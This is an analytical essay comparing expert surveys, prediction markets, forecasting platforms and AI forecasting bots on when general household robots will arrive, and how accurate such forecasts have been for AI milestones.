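Titotal agreed that some questions should be scorable but doubted that one answer could both be scored and show what a person believes. Someone who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has a 50% chance, or may think the panelists will vote at random. Titotal would ask how likely each scenario is, which one the panel is likely to choose, and how many panelists would recognise rapid progress if it happened. The Institute could score the last two answers and use the first to learn what people believe.

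Titotal's remedy is right for a broad question about AI progress. The scenarios need a vote because they are vague, so a simpler remedy for robots is to ask a specific question. If the question were whether a robot will unload a dishwasher in ten unfamiliar homes without help by the end of 2030, a judge could watch the robot and score the forecasts, and nobody would have to predict a panel's opinions.

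Karger also argued that the error had little effect on LEAP's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. That seems fair, and titotal agrees. Only one of the 18 questions was at issue, but it was one of the few about AI progress in general, and the Institute had cited it twice in its launch post.

Even a perfectly worded version would have revealed little about household robots. The Institute told panelists that they might expect fast progress in some abilities and slow progress in others, and asked them to choose the best match overall. Someone who expects brilliant software and clumsy robots could reasonably predict a majority for "moderate" or even "rapid", while someone who expects good robots but disappointing research tools might predict a majority for "slow". Each scenario has a line or two about robots, and the answers don't show how much weight panelists gave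 those lines.

At most, we can say that in mid-2025 the survey's designers thought a slow coffee-making robot belonged in an unexciting version of 2030. This isn't a forecast by the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute used the scenarios again in the survey of May and June 2026, when it asked how likely various disasters would be if progress turned out slow or rapid.

### Sixty-five experts on housework

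For *The future(s) of unpaid work* (*PLOS ONE*, 2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues put a more direct question to an earlier panel of 65 AI experts, 29 in the UK and 36 in Japan. The experts estimated what percentage of the time people currently spend on each of 17 kinds of housework and care could be automated in five years and in ten. They answered in 2020 and 2021, so the ten-year forecasts are for 2030 and 2031.

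On average, the experts thought automation could take over 39% of the time spent on a task within ten years. Their estimate was highest for grocery shopping, at 59%, and lowest for physical childcare, at 21%. For washing dishes it was 47%, the figure Bouchard cited in the argument over LEAP.

These figures estimate how much of the work will be automated, but they are easy to misread as probabilities. An answer of 47% for dishes could mean that machines will do about half the work in every kitchen, or all of it in half the kitchens. An average of 47% could also come from a divided panel, with some experts expecting almost complete automation and others almost none. Bouchard found the question confusing for much the same reason.

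Not all of these forecasts are about robots. A household can automate much of its grocery shopping with a website and a delivery van, which may be why shopping came first. Dishwashing is a better guide to household robots, since most households that want a dishwasher can already buy one and much of the remaining work is physical: scraping, loading, unloading and washing the pans that don't fit. A robot that loaded and unloaded the dishwasher might well save about half the time this work takes.

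This makes the 47% Bouchard's best evidence. The robot that would justify it in 2030 is fairly close to the one in LEAP's slow scenario, so the earlier panel's central expectation became the low end of the later survey. However, the earlier experts answered before the recent advances in robot learning, and LEAP's organisers had good reason to expect more.

Forecasts also varied with the experts' country and gender. Experts in the UK expected 42% of the time spent on an average task to be automated within ten years, compared with 36% for those in Japan. Men were more optimistic than women in the UK but less so in Japan, where the men were notably pessimistic. Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues connect this to the unequal division of housework in Japanese homes.

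Their explanation is plausible, since an expert who rarely does the laundry may misjudge what it involves or how much people would want to hand it over. But dividing 65 people by country and sex leaves about 16 in each group, so a few unusual answers could produce a noticeable difference. The safer conclusion is that the choice of experts can shift a panel's forecast even when they all work on AI, as a panel recruited only in Britain would have given a higher number.

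The five-year forecasts came due in 2025 and 2026, and how accurate they look depends on what "can be automated" means. Anyone who predicted modest automation of folding and tidying could cite results from laboratories and company tests, but there were fewer such results for dishes and cooking.

The results were much worse for households that wanted to save time. NEO's remote operators don't change this, because they only move the work to another person. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes reported autonomy in homes as limited to individual tasks, with remote operation covering the rest. As an example of what is still missing, it gives a request to prepare the living room for visitors without disturbing the children's puzzle, where the robot must work out which objects to move, where to put them and when the job is finished. By late 2026, machines had taken over almost none of the physical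 housework in ordinary homes beyond what dishwashers, robot vacuums and similar appliances already did in 2020. Any large five-year forecast for those chores was too high if it referred to homes, and only partly defensible if it referred to laboratories.

ESPAI's question about folding laundry leaves less room for such arguments, because it names one task and compares the machine with a human worker.

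### Roboticists who disagree

People who build robots also give their own dates in interviews and essays, and these often get more attention than a survey. David Reger, chief executive of the German company Neura Robotics, which sells robots, is at the optimistic end. He expects robots to take over every physical task within two to five years, according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*. Taken literally, that includes household chores such as cooking and ironing, so robots would have to go from barely starting on some chores to mastering all of them in that time.

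Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, considers humanoids among the most hyped things today. He thinks getting a technology to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than getting it to work for a few dozen satisfied customers. He argues that supply chains, deployment and customer support don't follow automatically, though people assume they will. He compares humanoids to driverless taxis. Waymo's cars carry passengers in San Francisco, but they are very few compared with the city's other cars, and one dropped Brooks at the wrong place after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. In his view, a new technology takes decades to reshape an economy.

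The Economist is less cautious than he is. Its *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) argues that humanoids will arrive sooner than readers think, and that they may enter homes first, rather than factories and warehouses as is commonly expected.

Specialists have also been too pessimistic about particular skills. For example, the roboticist behind the robot "Olympics" was too pessimistic about the tasks he thought would need a sense of touch.

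These people chose their own questions, so averaging their opinions wouldn't produce a panel forecast. Reger describes what robots will be able to do, while Brooks mostly discusses how long it takes to deploy them widely. They would still disagree if they answered the same question, but probably by less than their public statements suggest. A few dozen satisfied households might be enough to resolve the Manifold market, and Brooks argues that satisfying that many is easier than deploying robots widely.

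## What do Metaculus and prediction markets say about household robots?

Unlike the expert panels, the crowds on Metaculus and Manifold have made forecasts about the general household robot itself. Their forecasts differed in autumn 2025, before the 2026 robot results, which included Figure's test in 30 homes.

### Manifold's price

According to one trader's comment, the Manifold price rose from 40% in August 2024 to 60% a few months later. It then fell over 2025.

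| Reading | Chance before 2030 | Traders | Play money traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, January 2025 | 67% | 560 | 260,000 |
| Manifold, July 2025 | 52% | 599 | 390,000 |
| Manifold, late November 2025 | 53% | 636 | 540,000 |
| Manifold, mid-December 2025 | 49% | 640 | 540,000 |

When one trader asked why the price hadn't risen over the past year, another answered that timelines had "extended in general", meaning that people had pushed back many kinds of AI forecasts.

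Part of the fall needs no such explanation, because the chance of meeting a deadline usually drops as the deadline gets closer and nothing happens. Suppose traders in January 2025 thought the robot had the same chance of arriving in each year, provided it hadn't arrived already. A 67% chance over five years leaves a 33% chance of no robot. With four years left, the chance of a robot would be

$$1 - 0.33^{4/5} \approx 0.59$$

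On that assumption, the passage of time explains 8 of the 18 points. The real share is probably smaller. Most people who expected the robot by 2030 presumably expected it late in the decade, so a year without it wouldn't have surprised them much.

The price also depends on how much play money the traders have left. One trader placed a standing order to buy 10,000 units' worth of YES at 46%, and would have bought at up to 70% with unlimited funds. At other times, traders placed orders of 5,000 and 8,000 units on NO at 55%. Large orders like these tend to keep the price in a narrow band, because anyone who wants to push the price past them has to fill them first. Another trader was still confident but had run out of play money, so they couldn't move the price.

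Much of the argument in the comments is about whether software or hardware is the obstacle. One optimist pointed out that a robot can already do nearly all the chores when a human operates it, so only the software is missing. A sceptic replied that nobody had built a home device with three, or arguably even two, motorised joints in a row that was as reliable as an ordinary appliance. Robots still break down because of dirty sensors and worn cables, and a kitchen adds airborne grease.

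The sceptic's point matters more for a product than for this market, because Matthew Barnett's criteria set no minimum lifespan. A robot that needed a technician every month could still qualify if it did its chores well between visits. But it would have to meet every criterion, and no company is designing a robot specifically to meet them. As one trader noted, the first robot to qualify would probably need to be more capable than the list suggests.

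### From a range of dates to a probability

Metaculus forecasters give a date, so comparing their forecasts with Manifold's takes some arithmetic. In October 2025, the median forecast of 53 forecasters was August 2032, with a range of 24 April 2029 to June 2038. On another question, Metaculus labels the ends of such a range as the lower and upper quartiles, so the forecast puts 25% of the probability before 24 April 2029 and 25% after June 2038.

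The start of 2030 falls about 0.69 years after the lower quartile. The median comes about 3.31 years after it. If the forecasters spread their probability evenly between those two dates, their chance of a robot before 2030 was

$$0.25 + 0.25 \times \frac{0.69}{3.31} \approx 0.30$$

The slightly earlier dates from November give 32%. Manifold was between 49% and 53% that autumn, so the two crowds differed by about 20 points on nearly the same event. Their median dates were a little over two years apart.

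The even spread is an assumption, since the quartile and the median show only that the chance before 2030 was between 25% and 50%. But to match Manifold, the Metaculus forecasters would have had to put almost a quarter of their probability on the last eight months of 2029 and almost none on the next two and a half years. Even to reach 40%, they would have had to consider those eight months about three times as likely, month for month, as the whole period up to the median. Nothing about robots makes late 2029 that much more likely, so 30% is a fair reading of their forecast.

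A bigger worry is that some Metaculus forecasts may be out of date. A question about when a machine will match a kindergartner at building with LEGO had 219 forecasters in October 2025, four times as many as the household robot question. Its lower quartile was 28 April 2025, so a quarter of the probability was on earlier dates, although the question was still open six months later. Some forecasters may have thought a machine had already done it, but many had probably just not updated their forecasts. The household robot's range has no such obvious fault, and its dates moved between October and November.

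### Related questions on Metaculus

The largest recent change is on a question about a cheaper robot with less demanding requirements. Forecasters estimate the chance that, before 2030, a company will sell a general-purpose robot for under $20,000 that can learn new tasks from video. In October 2025, about 70 people gave this a 45% chance. The forecast was 50% by early November, with 80 forecasters, and 74% in July 2026, with 112, according to Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*.

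The reasons listed there for a high probability include progress in learning from video and Chinese mass production. Many robots, including humanoids, already cost less than $20,000, though NEO, at exactly $20,000, is a dollar over the limit. The list also includes uncertainty about the resolution criteria, presumably because a generous judge might accept a robot that learns only simple tasks. But robots still need teleoperation to learn complex tasks.

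The 74% is not an estimate for the household robot, because the question's title includes no 5% failure limit or list of chores. A robot might qualify while failing at much of what it tries. Also, 40 of the 112 forecasters had joined since October, so we can't tell from the median alone how far the original group changed its mind. Still, a rise of nearly 30 points suggests that Metaculus forecasters grew more optimistic about robots during 2026, and their median date for the household robot may have moved earlier too.

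Sales forecasts look harder to defend. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast was that companies would sell 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. The median had been 4.7 million in November 2024, with a middle half from 1.6 million to 11.3 million. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects shipments of all humanoids to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grow by the same percentage each year, they will total about 2.4 million over the five years, including factory and warehouse robots.

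The Metaculus forecasters expected more humanoids in homes than the bank expects in all settings combined, even though the bank's forecast already implies faster growth than in the early market for electric vehicles. Only 23 people had answered the Metaculus question. It is also due to resolve at the end of 2029, a year before the end of the sales period it covers. Someone would probably have corrected that error if more people had been forecasting on the question.

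Metaculus's question about a robot that can change a baby's diaper has even fewer forecasters. In October 2024, the median forecast from 17 people was June 2040. A year later, the median from 18 people was July 2041, and the middle half ran from November 2033 to September 2061. That median is nine years later than the one for the household robot, which is reasonable for a machine that must be on sale to the public and safe with an infant. But the middle half spans about 28 years, so the forecast gives little idea of when such a robot will arrive.

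A newer set of questions, the Epoch AI Robotics Series, includes one on whether robots will spread widely through US households before 2033. In early December 2026 the forecast was 3.77 "criteria fulfilled", according to *Questions by exmateriae*, the Metaculus page of the forecaster who wrote the question. This is the expected number of criteria met, so it can't be converted into a probability or a date. Eighteen people had answered the question, compared with 107 for the same forecaster's question about the review score of the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*.

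Exmateriae also asked when general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house on their own. The median of 16 forecasters was August 2032. The median for the household robot, as of November 2025, was April 2032, and the Metaculus median for a general-purpose robotic manipulator costing under $1,000 was July 2032. It would be surprising if three such different achievements arrived within four months of each other. With so few people answering, the 2032 date may partly reflect a general guess about when robots will work, rather than a separate estimate for house building.

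### Kalshi, Polymarket and small markets

On real-money markets, people have been betting on whether Tesla will put its humanoid robot, Optimus, on sale by the end of 2026. The outcome of that bet doesn't depend on whether the robot does any housework.

Solflare's *Tesla Optimus released this year?*, a listing on a cryptocurrency wallet, showed a Kalshi price of 17% in June 2026. The contract pays if "the Tesla Optimus (or another humanoid robot)" is on sale to the public before 31 December. Taken literally, the words in brackets could include NEO, which 1X was already selling, but then the price should have been close to 100%. Traders evidently took them to mean another Tesla humanoid, since the rules name Tesla as the source for the outcome.

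Polymarket's rules are more precise. The robot must be a two-legged humanoid for consumers, and Tesla must offer it to the public through its own consumer channel, with a live checkout or a paid deposit. Factory use, pilots with business partners and free waiting lists don't count. Because a deposit is enough, the contract could pay out long before any buyer received a robot.

The Polymarket price was 9% in late August 2026, down from a peak of 33% a month earlier, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's Tesla Has 'Massive Advantage' Before Selling Optimus in the Market* (2026). That swing shouldn't be given much weight. By June, 104 people had traded about $6,000 in total, according to the data site Struct. The market had $1,455 in liquidity (the money available to take the other side of a trade), so one person with a few hundred dollars could probably have moved the price. The low August price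 looks sensible in hindsight. In December, Elon Musk put large-scale production at around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, though Tesla could take deposits before then.

Metaculus forecasters had much the same view of Tesla as Kalshi's traders. In October 2025, the median forecast among 161 of them was that Tesla's robot would reach US consumers in May 2029, and the lower quartile was 9 July 2027. If that first 25% of the probability is spread evenly over the 21 months before July 2027, about 17% falls before the end of 2026, the same as Kalshi's price in June 2026.

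Some Manifold markets are more directly about household robots, but they have so few traders that their prices reflect only the opinions of a few hobbyists. A market on whether 1X would deliver at least one NEO to a customer's home by 30 June 2026 was priced at 9%, with five traders and 236 units of play money traded, more than a quarter of it in a single 66-unit trade (Manifold, *1X NEO humanoid robot ships to first consumer homes by June 30*). In April 2025, four traders on another market gave a 14% chance that a humanoid able to tidy a home would be available for under $5,000 by the end of 2028 (Manifold, *Will the least expensive home humanoid robot cost less than $5,000*).

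### The forecasts side by side

The table below adds the expert forecasts. Its two oldest entries come from the first ESPAI survey, in 2016. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists that survey's median dates.

| Event and threshold | Source | Asked | People | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, general household robot | Metaculus | Nov 2025 | 53 | April 2032 |
| Reliable, general household robot before 2030 | Manifold | Dec 2025 | 640 | 49% |
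| Robot under $20,000 that learns from video, on sale before 2030 | Metaculus | July 2026 | 112 | 74% |
| Tesla humanoid available to US consumers | Metaculus | Oct 2025 | 161 | May 2029 |
| Tesla humanoid on sale by end of 2026 | Kalshi, via Solflare | June 2026 | Unknown | 17% |
| Tesla humanoid on sale by end of 2026, deposits included | Polymarket, via Benzinga | Aug 2026 | 104 in June | 9% |
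| Humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031 | Metaculus | Oct 2025 | 23 | 3.47 million |
| Robot on sale that changes diapers unassisted | Metaculus | Nov 2025 | 18 | July 2041 |
| Machine matches a kindergartner at LEGO | Metaculus | Oct 2025 | 219 | March 2027 |
| Machine physically assembles any LEGO set | ESPAI, via Asterisk | 2016 | AI researchers | 2026 |
| Machine folds laundry as well as the best humans | ESPAI, via Asterisk | 2016 | AI researchers | Mid-2021 |
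| Share of time on an average household task that automation could take over within ten years | Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues | 2020–21 | 65 experts | 39% |
| Share of the panel that will choose "rapid" AI progress in 2030 | LEAP | 2025 | Experts | 23% |

The 20-point gap between Metaculus and Manifold on the household robot is mostly a real disagreement. Different criteria might explain some of it, but the question titles are almost identical and the forecasts were recorded only weeks apart. The gap between Metaculus and Bank of America on sales is also real. They were counting different things, but that should have made the Metaculus number smaller, and it was larger.

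Kalshi's 17% and Polymarket's 9% probably don't reflect a disagreement, because the readings are two months apart and Polymarket's price fell by 15 points in the month before the later reading. The 74% for a cheap robot that learns from video and the 49% for a household robot are about different machines, as are the medians of 2032 and 2041, so one forecaster could hold all four views without contradiction.

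No expert forecast in the table covers the same event as a crowd forecast, but the LEGO questions come closest. In 2016 the researchers expected a machine to assemble any LEGO set by 2026. In 2025 the Metaculus crowd expected a machine to match a small child at LEGO in 2027. The experts look more aggressive because they gave the earlier date for what sounds like the harder task, but the crowd had seen nine more years of robotics.

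The survey by Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues is the easiest to misuse. By the time Slashdot passed on The Guardian's report as *Almost 40% of Domestic Tasks Could Be Done By Robots 'Within Decade'*, the share of time that could be automated by any means had become a share of tasks that robots could do. The survey's 47% for washing dishes is also a share of time, not a probability, so it does not confirm Manifold's 49%, despite the similar number.

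## Which method has been more accurate outside AI?

People choose whether to forecast on Metaculus or trade on Manifold, so if one site were more accurate, the reason might be its members rather than its method. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by assigning forecasters to a method at random.

### Markets against polls

More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. Some traded in a prediction market and were ranked by earnings. The rest stated probabilities in a prediction poll, much as people do on Metaculus, and were ranked by Brier score. Some poll forecasters worked alone and others in teams, which had up to 15 members according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*.

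The winner depended on how the researchers combined the poll answers. In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than the plain average of the polls. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave old forecasts less weight, gave people with good records more weight, and recalibrated the result.

Recalibrating usually means pushing the average away from 50%. This can help because averaging ignores the fact that people know different things. Suppose three people start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds:

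$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^3 \approx 12.7$$

Odds of 12.7 to 1 equal a probability of about 93%. If the three forecasters had all read the same article, however, 70% would be right, and moving it closer to 100% would make it less accurate. Household robot forecasters mostly watch the same company videos, so there is less reason to move their average very far toward 0% or 100%.

Few published forecasts get all three adjustments, though the experiment is often cited as evidence that polls are more accurate than markets. Metaculus' Community Prediction adjusts only for the age of forecasts, and LEAP's median uses none of the three. The closest method to LEAP's median in the experiment was the plain average, which was less accurate than the market.

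The polls' biggest advantage came at the beginning of long questions. Long questions in a tournament like this last for months, so the advantage may not hold for a question about 2032.

According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the comparison excluded superforecasters, so they can't explain the polls' success. Forecasters can also combine the two methods. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found that combining market prices with people's stated beliefs was significantly more accurate than using prices alone, so the prices evidently didn't reflect everything people knew.

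### Scientists who bet on replications

Those forecasters were mostly not specialists. A closer match for an expert panel comes from projects that repeated published experiments in the social and behavioural sciences. Before the results were in, scientists answered a survey about which findings would hold up, then traded on the same question in a prediction market.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon et al., 2021) pooled four projects in which scientists forecast whether published findings would replicate, first in a survey and then by trading in a prediction market. Across 103 findings, the market price was on the correct side of 50% for 73%. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for average survey answers, so trading added very little to the survey.

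This suggests that a market of LEAP's experts wouldn't give very different forecasts from LEAP itself. If forecasts from real markets and expert panels do differ, a more likely reason is that the participants or the questions are different.

### Do superforecasters beat experts?

The idea that generalists forecast better than experts owes a lot to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent years collecting political and economic predictions from specialists. He reported in his 2005 book that their predictions were barely better than chance, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters. People then began to say that superforecasters had beaten US intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read classified information.

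In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech and Yagudin (2022) looked for every study that could support claims that top forecasters are more accurate than others. They were 99% confident that top forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. They found surprisingly few studies comparing top forecasters with experts, and many of those were poor. In some, the experts had aims other than accuracy, and others had too few experts to make a good combined forecast.

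The 30% figure comes from a study that used 139 geopolitical questions to compare prices in the analysts' internal prediction market with various ways of combining forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The project's best algorithm beat the analysts' market by about 30%. But the project's own prediction market did only about as well as the analysts' market, and the plain average of its forecasters did notably worse. Much as in the experiment by Atanasov and colleagues, whether the volunteers beat the analysts depended on how the researchers combined the volunteers' forecasts.

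The winning algorithm drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as a few dozen superforecasters, as a reader pointed out under the review. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since acknowledged that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

It is also unclear how expert the analysts were. Another commenter noted that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble. A fair test would compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts on the experts' own subject. Leech and Yagudin found only one such study, which was unpublished, and the forecasters led by about 3%. In the study they considered the best, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly.

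The evidence from outside AI shows at most a small advantage for superforecasters over experts. Leech and Yagudin suspected that even this might not hold for machine learning, since predicting what a larger model will be able to do takes some understanding of how such models improve. They suggested looking for machine learning specialists who enjoy forecasting, though they were only 40% confident in this view. Robotics may be similar, since someone who has never tried to make a robot hand pick up a fork may not know which part of a robot video is impressive.

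The review was less tentative about markets. It put 85% confidence in a set of conclusions, including that polls generally beat the markets of the time, which had little trading and little variety among traders. Kalshi and Polymarket have grown enormously since 2022, so that conclusion may no longer apply to their busiest contracts, but it still fits Polymarket's thinly traded contract on Tesla's robot.

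### What happens when the closing date is far away

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that closed within months, and few of them were about technology. Researchers prefer short questions because they can score them before the funding runs out. Superforecasters also earned that title on questions that mostly closed within a year. Nobody has had time to build a comparable record on ten-year questions, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) calls excellent forecasters "an imperfect fit" for long-term questions.

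There is some direct evidence on how the time left until an event affects the accuracy of prediction markets. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, studied 1,787 markets on the betting site Intrade, covering sport, politics and other events such as the Academy Awards. They included only markets that ran for about a month or more, which together had over half a million trades.

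| Price | How often the event happened, all markets | Political markets only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80% | 87.4% | 92.8% |

Prices were too close to 50%. Unlikely events happened less often than their prices implied, and likely events happened more often. The bias was stronger when a market had more than 100 days to run, and prices were reasonably accurate near the close. Page and Clemen argue that because traders have to lock up money until a market closes, many don't bother to correct a price they think is slightly wrong when the close is far off.

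This gives a rough way to adjust some of the robot prices. Kalshi's 17% for a Tesla humanoid was probably a little high, because the market had about six months left. Manifold's 49% for the household robot needs no adjustment, because the bias reverses direction at about 50%. But no market in the data lasted longer than 649 days, and Manifold's still had four years left in December 2025. Although the study shows that accuracy falls over a year or so, it can't show how far it falls over five years.

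Polls avoid this bias because nobody has to lock up money to state a probability. But poll respondents have little reason to return and update their answers when the date is distant, as the stale forecasts on Metaculus' LEGO question suggest.

### AI systems join the forecasters

The older studies all measured people. By 2026, AI systems had become about as accurate as professional forecasters on short questions. In summer 2026, ten professionals competed against the ten best bots in the latest of the FutureEval tournaments, which Metaculus has run since 2024. A negative score means the professionals (called Pros) did better than the bots.

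| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the Pros gave the actual outcome roughly 1.2 times as much probability as the bots did. At −1.25, the difference is about 1%. The spring result covered 99 questions, and its margin of error ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better. The Pros did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, according to Metaculus.

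Four individual Pros still beat every bot in the summer. As with human crowds, the accuracy of the average depended on whose forecasts it included. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. On its accuracy index, perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% to everything scores 50. When Harford wrote about it in October 2026, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose language models a little over 61. A score of 68.9 equals a Brier score of about 0.097, and 62.8 equals about 0.138.

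Software generates half of ForecastBench's questions from data series such as share prices, and AI systems have a clear advantage on these because they can look things up quickly. The other half come from forecasting sites and more often require judgment about one-off events. In July 2026, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on that half too, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

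In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the comparison, though it sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. The superforecasters answered in 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update. The AI systems answered different questions two years later, and the Institute adjusts statistically for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment also worries that AI systems copy crowd forecasts. In an earlier test, one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

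The first objection is serious, and the Institute warns that the adjustment gets less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. But FutureEval doesn't have this weakness, because its Pros and bots answer the same questions in the same season and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts, and it also found the two nearly equal. The copying matters more for anyone who wants a second opinion. A bot that repeats Manifold's price may be accurate, but its agreement with Manifold isn't evidence that the price is right.

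For short-term questions about robots, such as whether Tesla will take deposits by the end of the year, a good AI forecasting bot is now probably a better source than a market with five traders, and it can produce a forecast in minutes. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters about the Pope's travel plans for another.

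That kind of research helps most when the answer is already partly on record. No document lists which chores robots will be able to do in 2032. The spring FutureEval questions all closed between January and May, and the ForecastBench questions that had closed by early 2026 were mostly short-term and rich in data, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Researchers can't easily test long-range forecasting by giving a 2026 model old questions about the 2010s, because its training data includes the answers.

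AI systems also did significantly worse when asked how likely one event was if another happened, according to Alexander's account of a Forecasting Research Institute test from around November 2025. A forecast for 2032 involves many such questions, for instance whether robots will learn to cook if companies collect ten times as much video of people cooking.

Progress in AI may be hard for every kind of forecaster to predict. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of 2026, though that summer these forecasters had given it a 5% chance of doing so.

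## How accurate have expert panels been on AI milestones?

Expert panels also greatly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in ESPAI expected AI to solve a major open problem in about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Formal validation could take several years, but if the solution holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. Most of the panels' other wrong forecasts about software were also too late, though few by nearly as much.

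### How ESPAI asks its questions

AI Impacts has run ESPAI four times, with largely the same questions. In 2016, the organisers contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) answered, as Grace, Salvatier and colleagues report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Later rounds had 738 respondents in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

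The 2023 survey took respondents a median of about 16 minutes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that each respondent considered four of 39 tasks and gave three points on a curve for each, for example a 10% chance within two years, 50% within eight and 90% within thirty. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves for each task, usually about 250. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. These dates are less exact than they look, because both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

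ESPAI asks when a task will be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it within a year if the lab chose to. This makes the outcomes hard to date. By the time a company releases a system that can do the task, the task has probably been feasible for up to a year. If no lab tries, we may never find out that the task was feasible. The task descriptions also don't specify who judges whether a task is feasible, so any score for ESPAI depends partly on who does the scoring.

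*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. That should make the forecast dates too early, but for software milestones they have mostly been too late, so either the effect was small or something else outweighed it.

The late dates probably wouldn't have changed much if more people from AI companies had responded. Researchers in industry see new systems first, and in 2023 they were only 61% as likely to respond as the average researcher. But Grace and colleagues found that most personal characteristics had little connection with when people expected human-level AI.

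### ESPAI's record on software

The table leaves out physical tasks such as folding laundry. The outcome dates are approximate, except the one for the famous mathematics problem, which assumes that the solution holds.

| Milestone | Round | Date with a 50% chance | When AI could do it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | About 2023 | About a year too late |
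| Write a high-school essay that earns high grades | 2016 | 2026 | About 2023 | About three years too late |
| Build a payment website from a specification | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | By 2026 | Probably no more than three years too late |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | Partly by 2026 | Probably far too late |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 | 24 years too late |
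| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 | 28 years too late |

The two forecasts from 2016 were fairly accurate. At the time, machine translation was clumsy and no program could write a decent essay. The panel looked eight to ten years ahead and missed by one to three years, so its forecasts were still useful.

The 2022 round is harder to score directly, but the next round shows how quickly researchers revised their views. Grace and colleagues repeated 32 of the task questions about 14 months later, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The predicted dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. The date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers had evidently seen more progress than they expected.

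The experts' forecast for when AI would prove publishable mathematical theorems barely changed between 2022 and 2023. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. The milestone also requires the AI to come up with the theorems itself, so it may not be fully met, but the experts' forecast of 2045 looks much too late.

The 2023 dates are also inconsistent. Researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't expect one to solve a famous mathematics problem until 2050, even though solving such problems is one of the tasks humans do. Different groups answered the two questions, but the mismatch suggests that respondents hadn't thought very hard about how the milestones are related.

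An error of 28 years can also exaggerate how wrong the researchers were, because a median doesn't show how much chance they gave to an early solution. The 2023 round gives a rough idea. On the question about every task, the average curve reached 10% after four years and 50% after 24. If the curve for the mathematics problem had the same shape, with its median at 27 years, it would have reached 10% after

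$$27 \times \frac{4}{24} = 4.5 \text{ years}$$

AI solved the problem after three years, so the panel had probably given that outcome a somewhat under 10% chance. Well-calibrated forecasters should expect a few such surprises. The miss is still evidence that the panel was too cautious, but much weaker evidence than it seems from the 28 years.

Counting milestones reached ahead of their forecast dates, like this one, also makes the panel look more conservative than a full count would. By 2026, a forecast of 2054 could only have turned out to be too late. If the true date were 2080, nobody would know yet. The 2016 forecasts for 2024 and 2026 are a fairer test, because by now we would also know if they had been too early.

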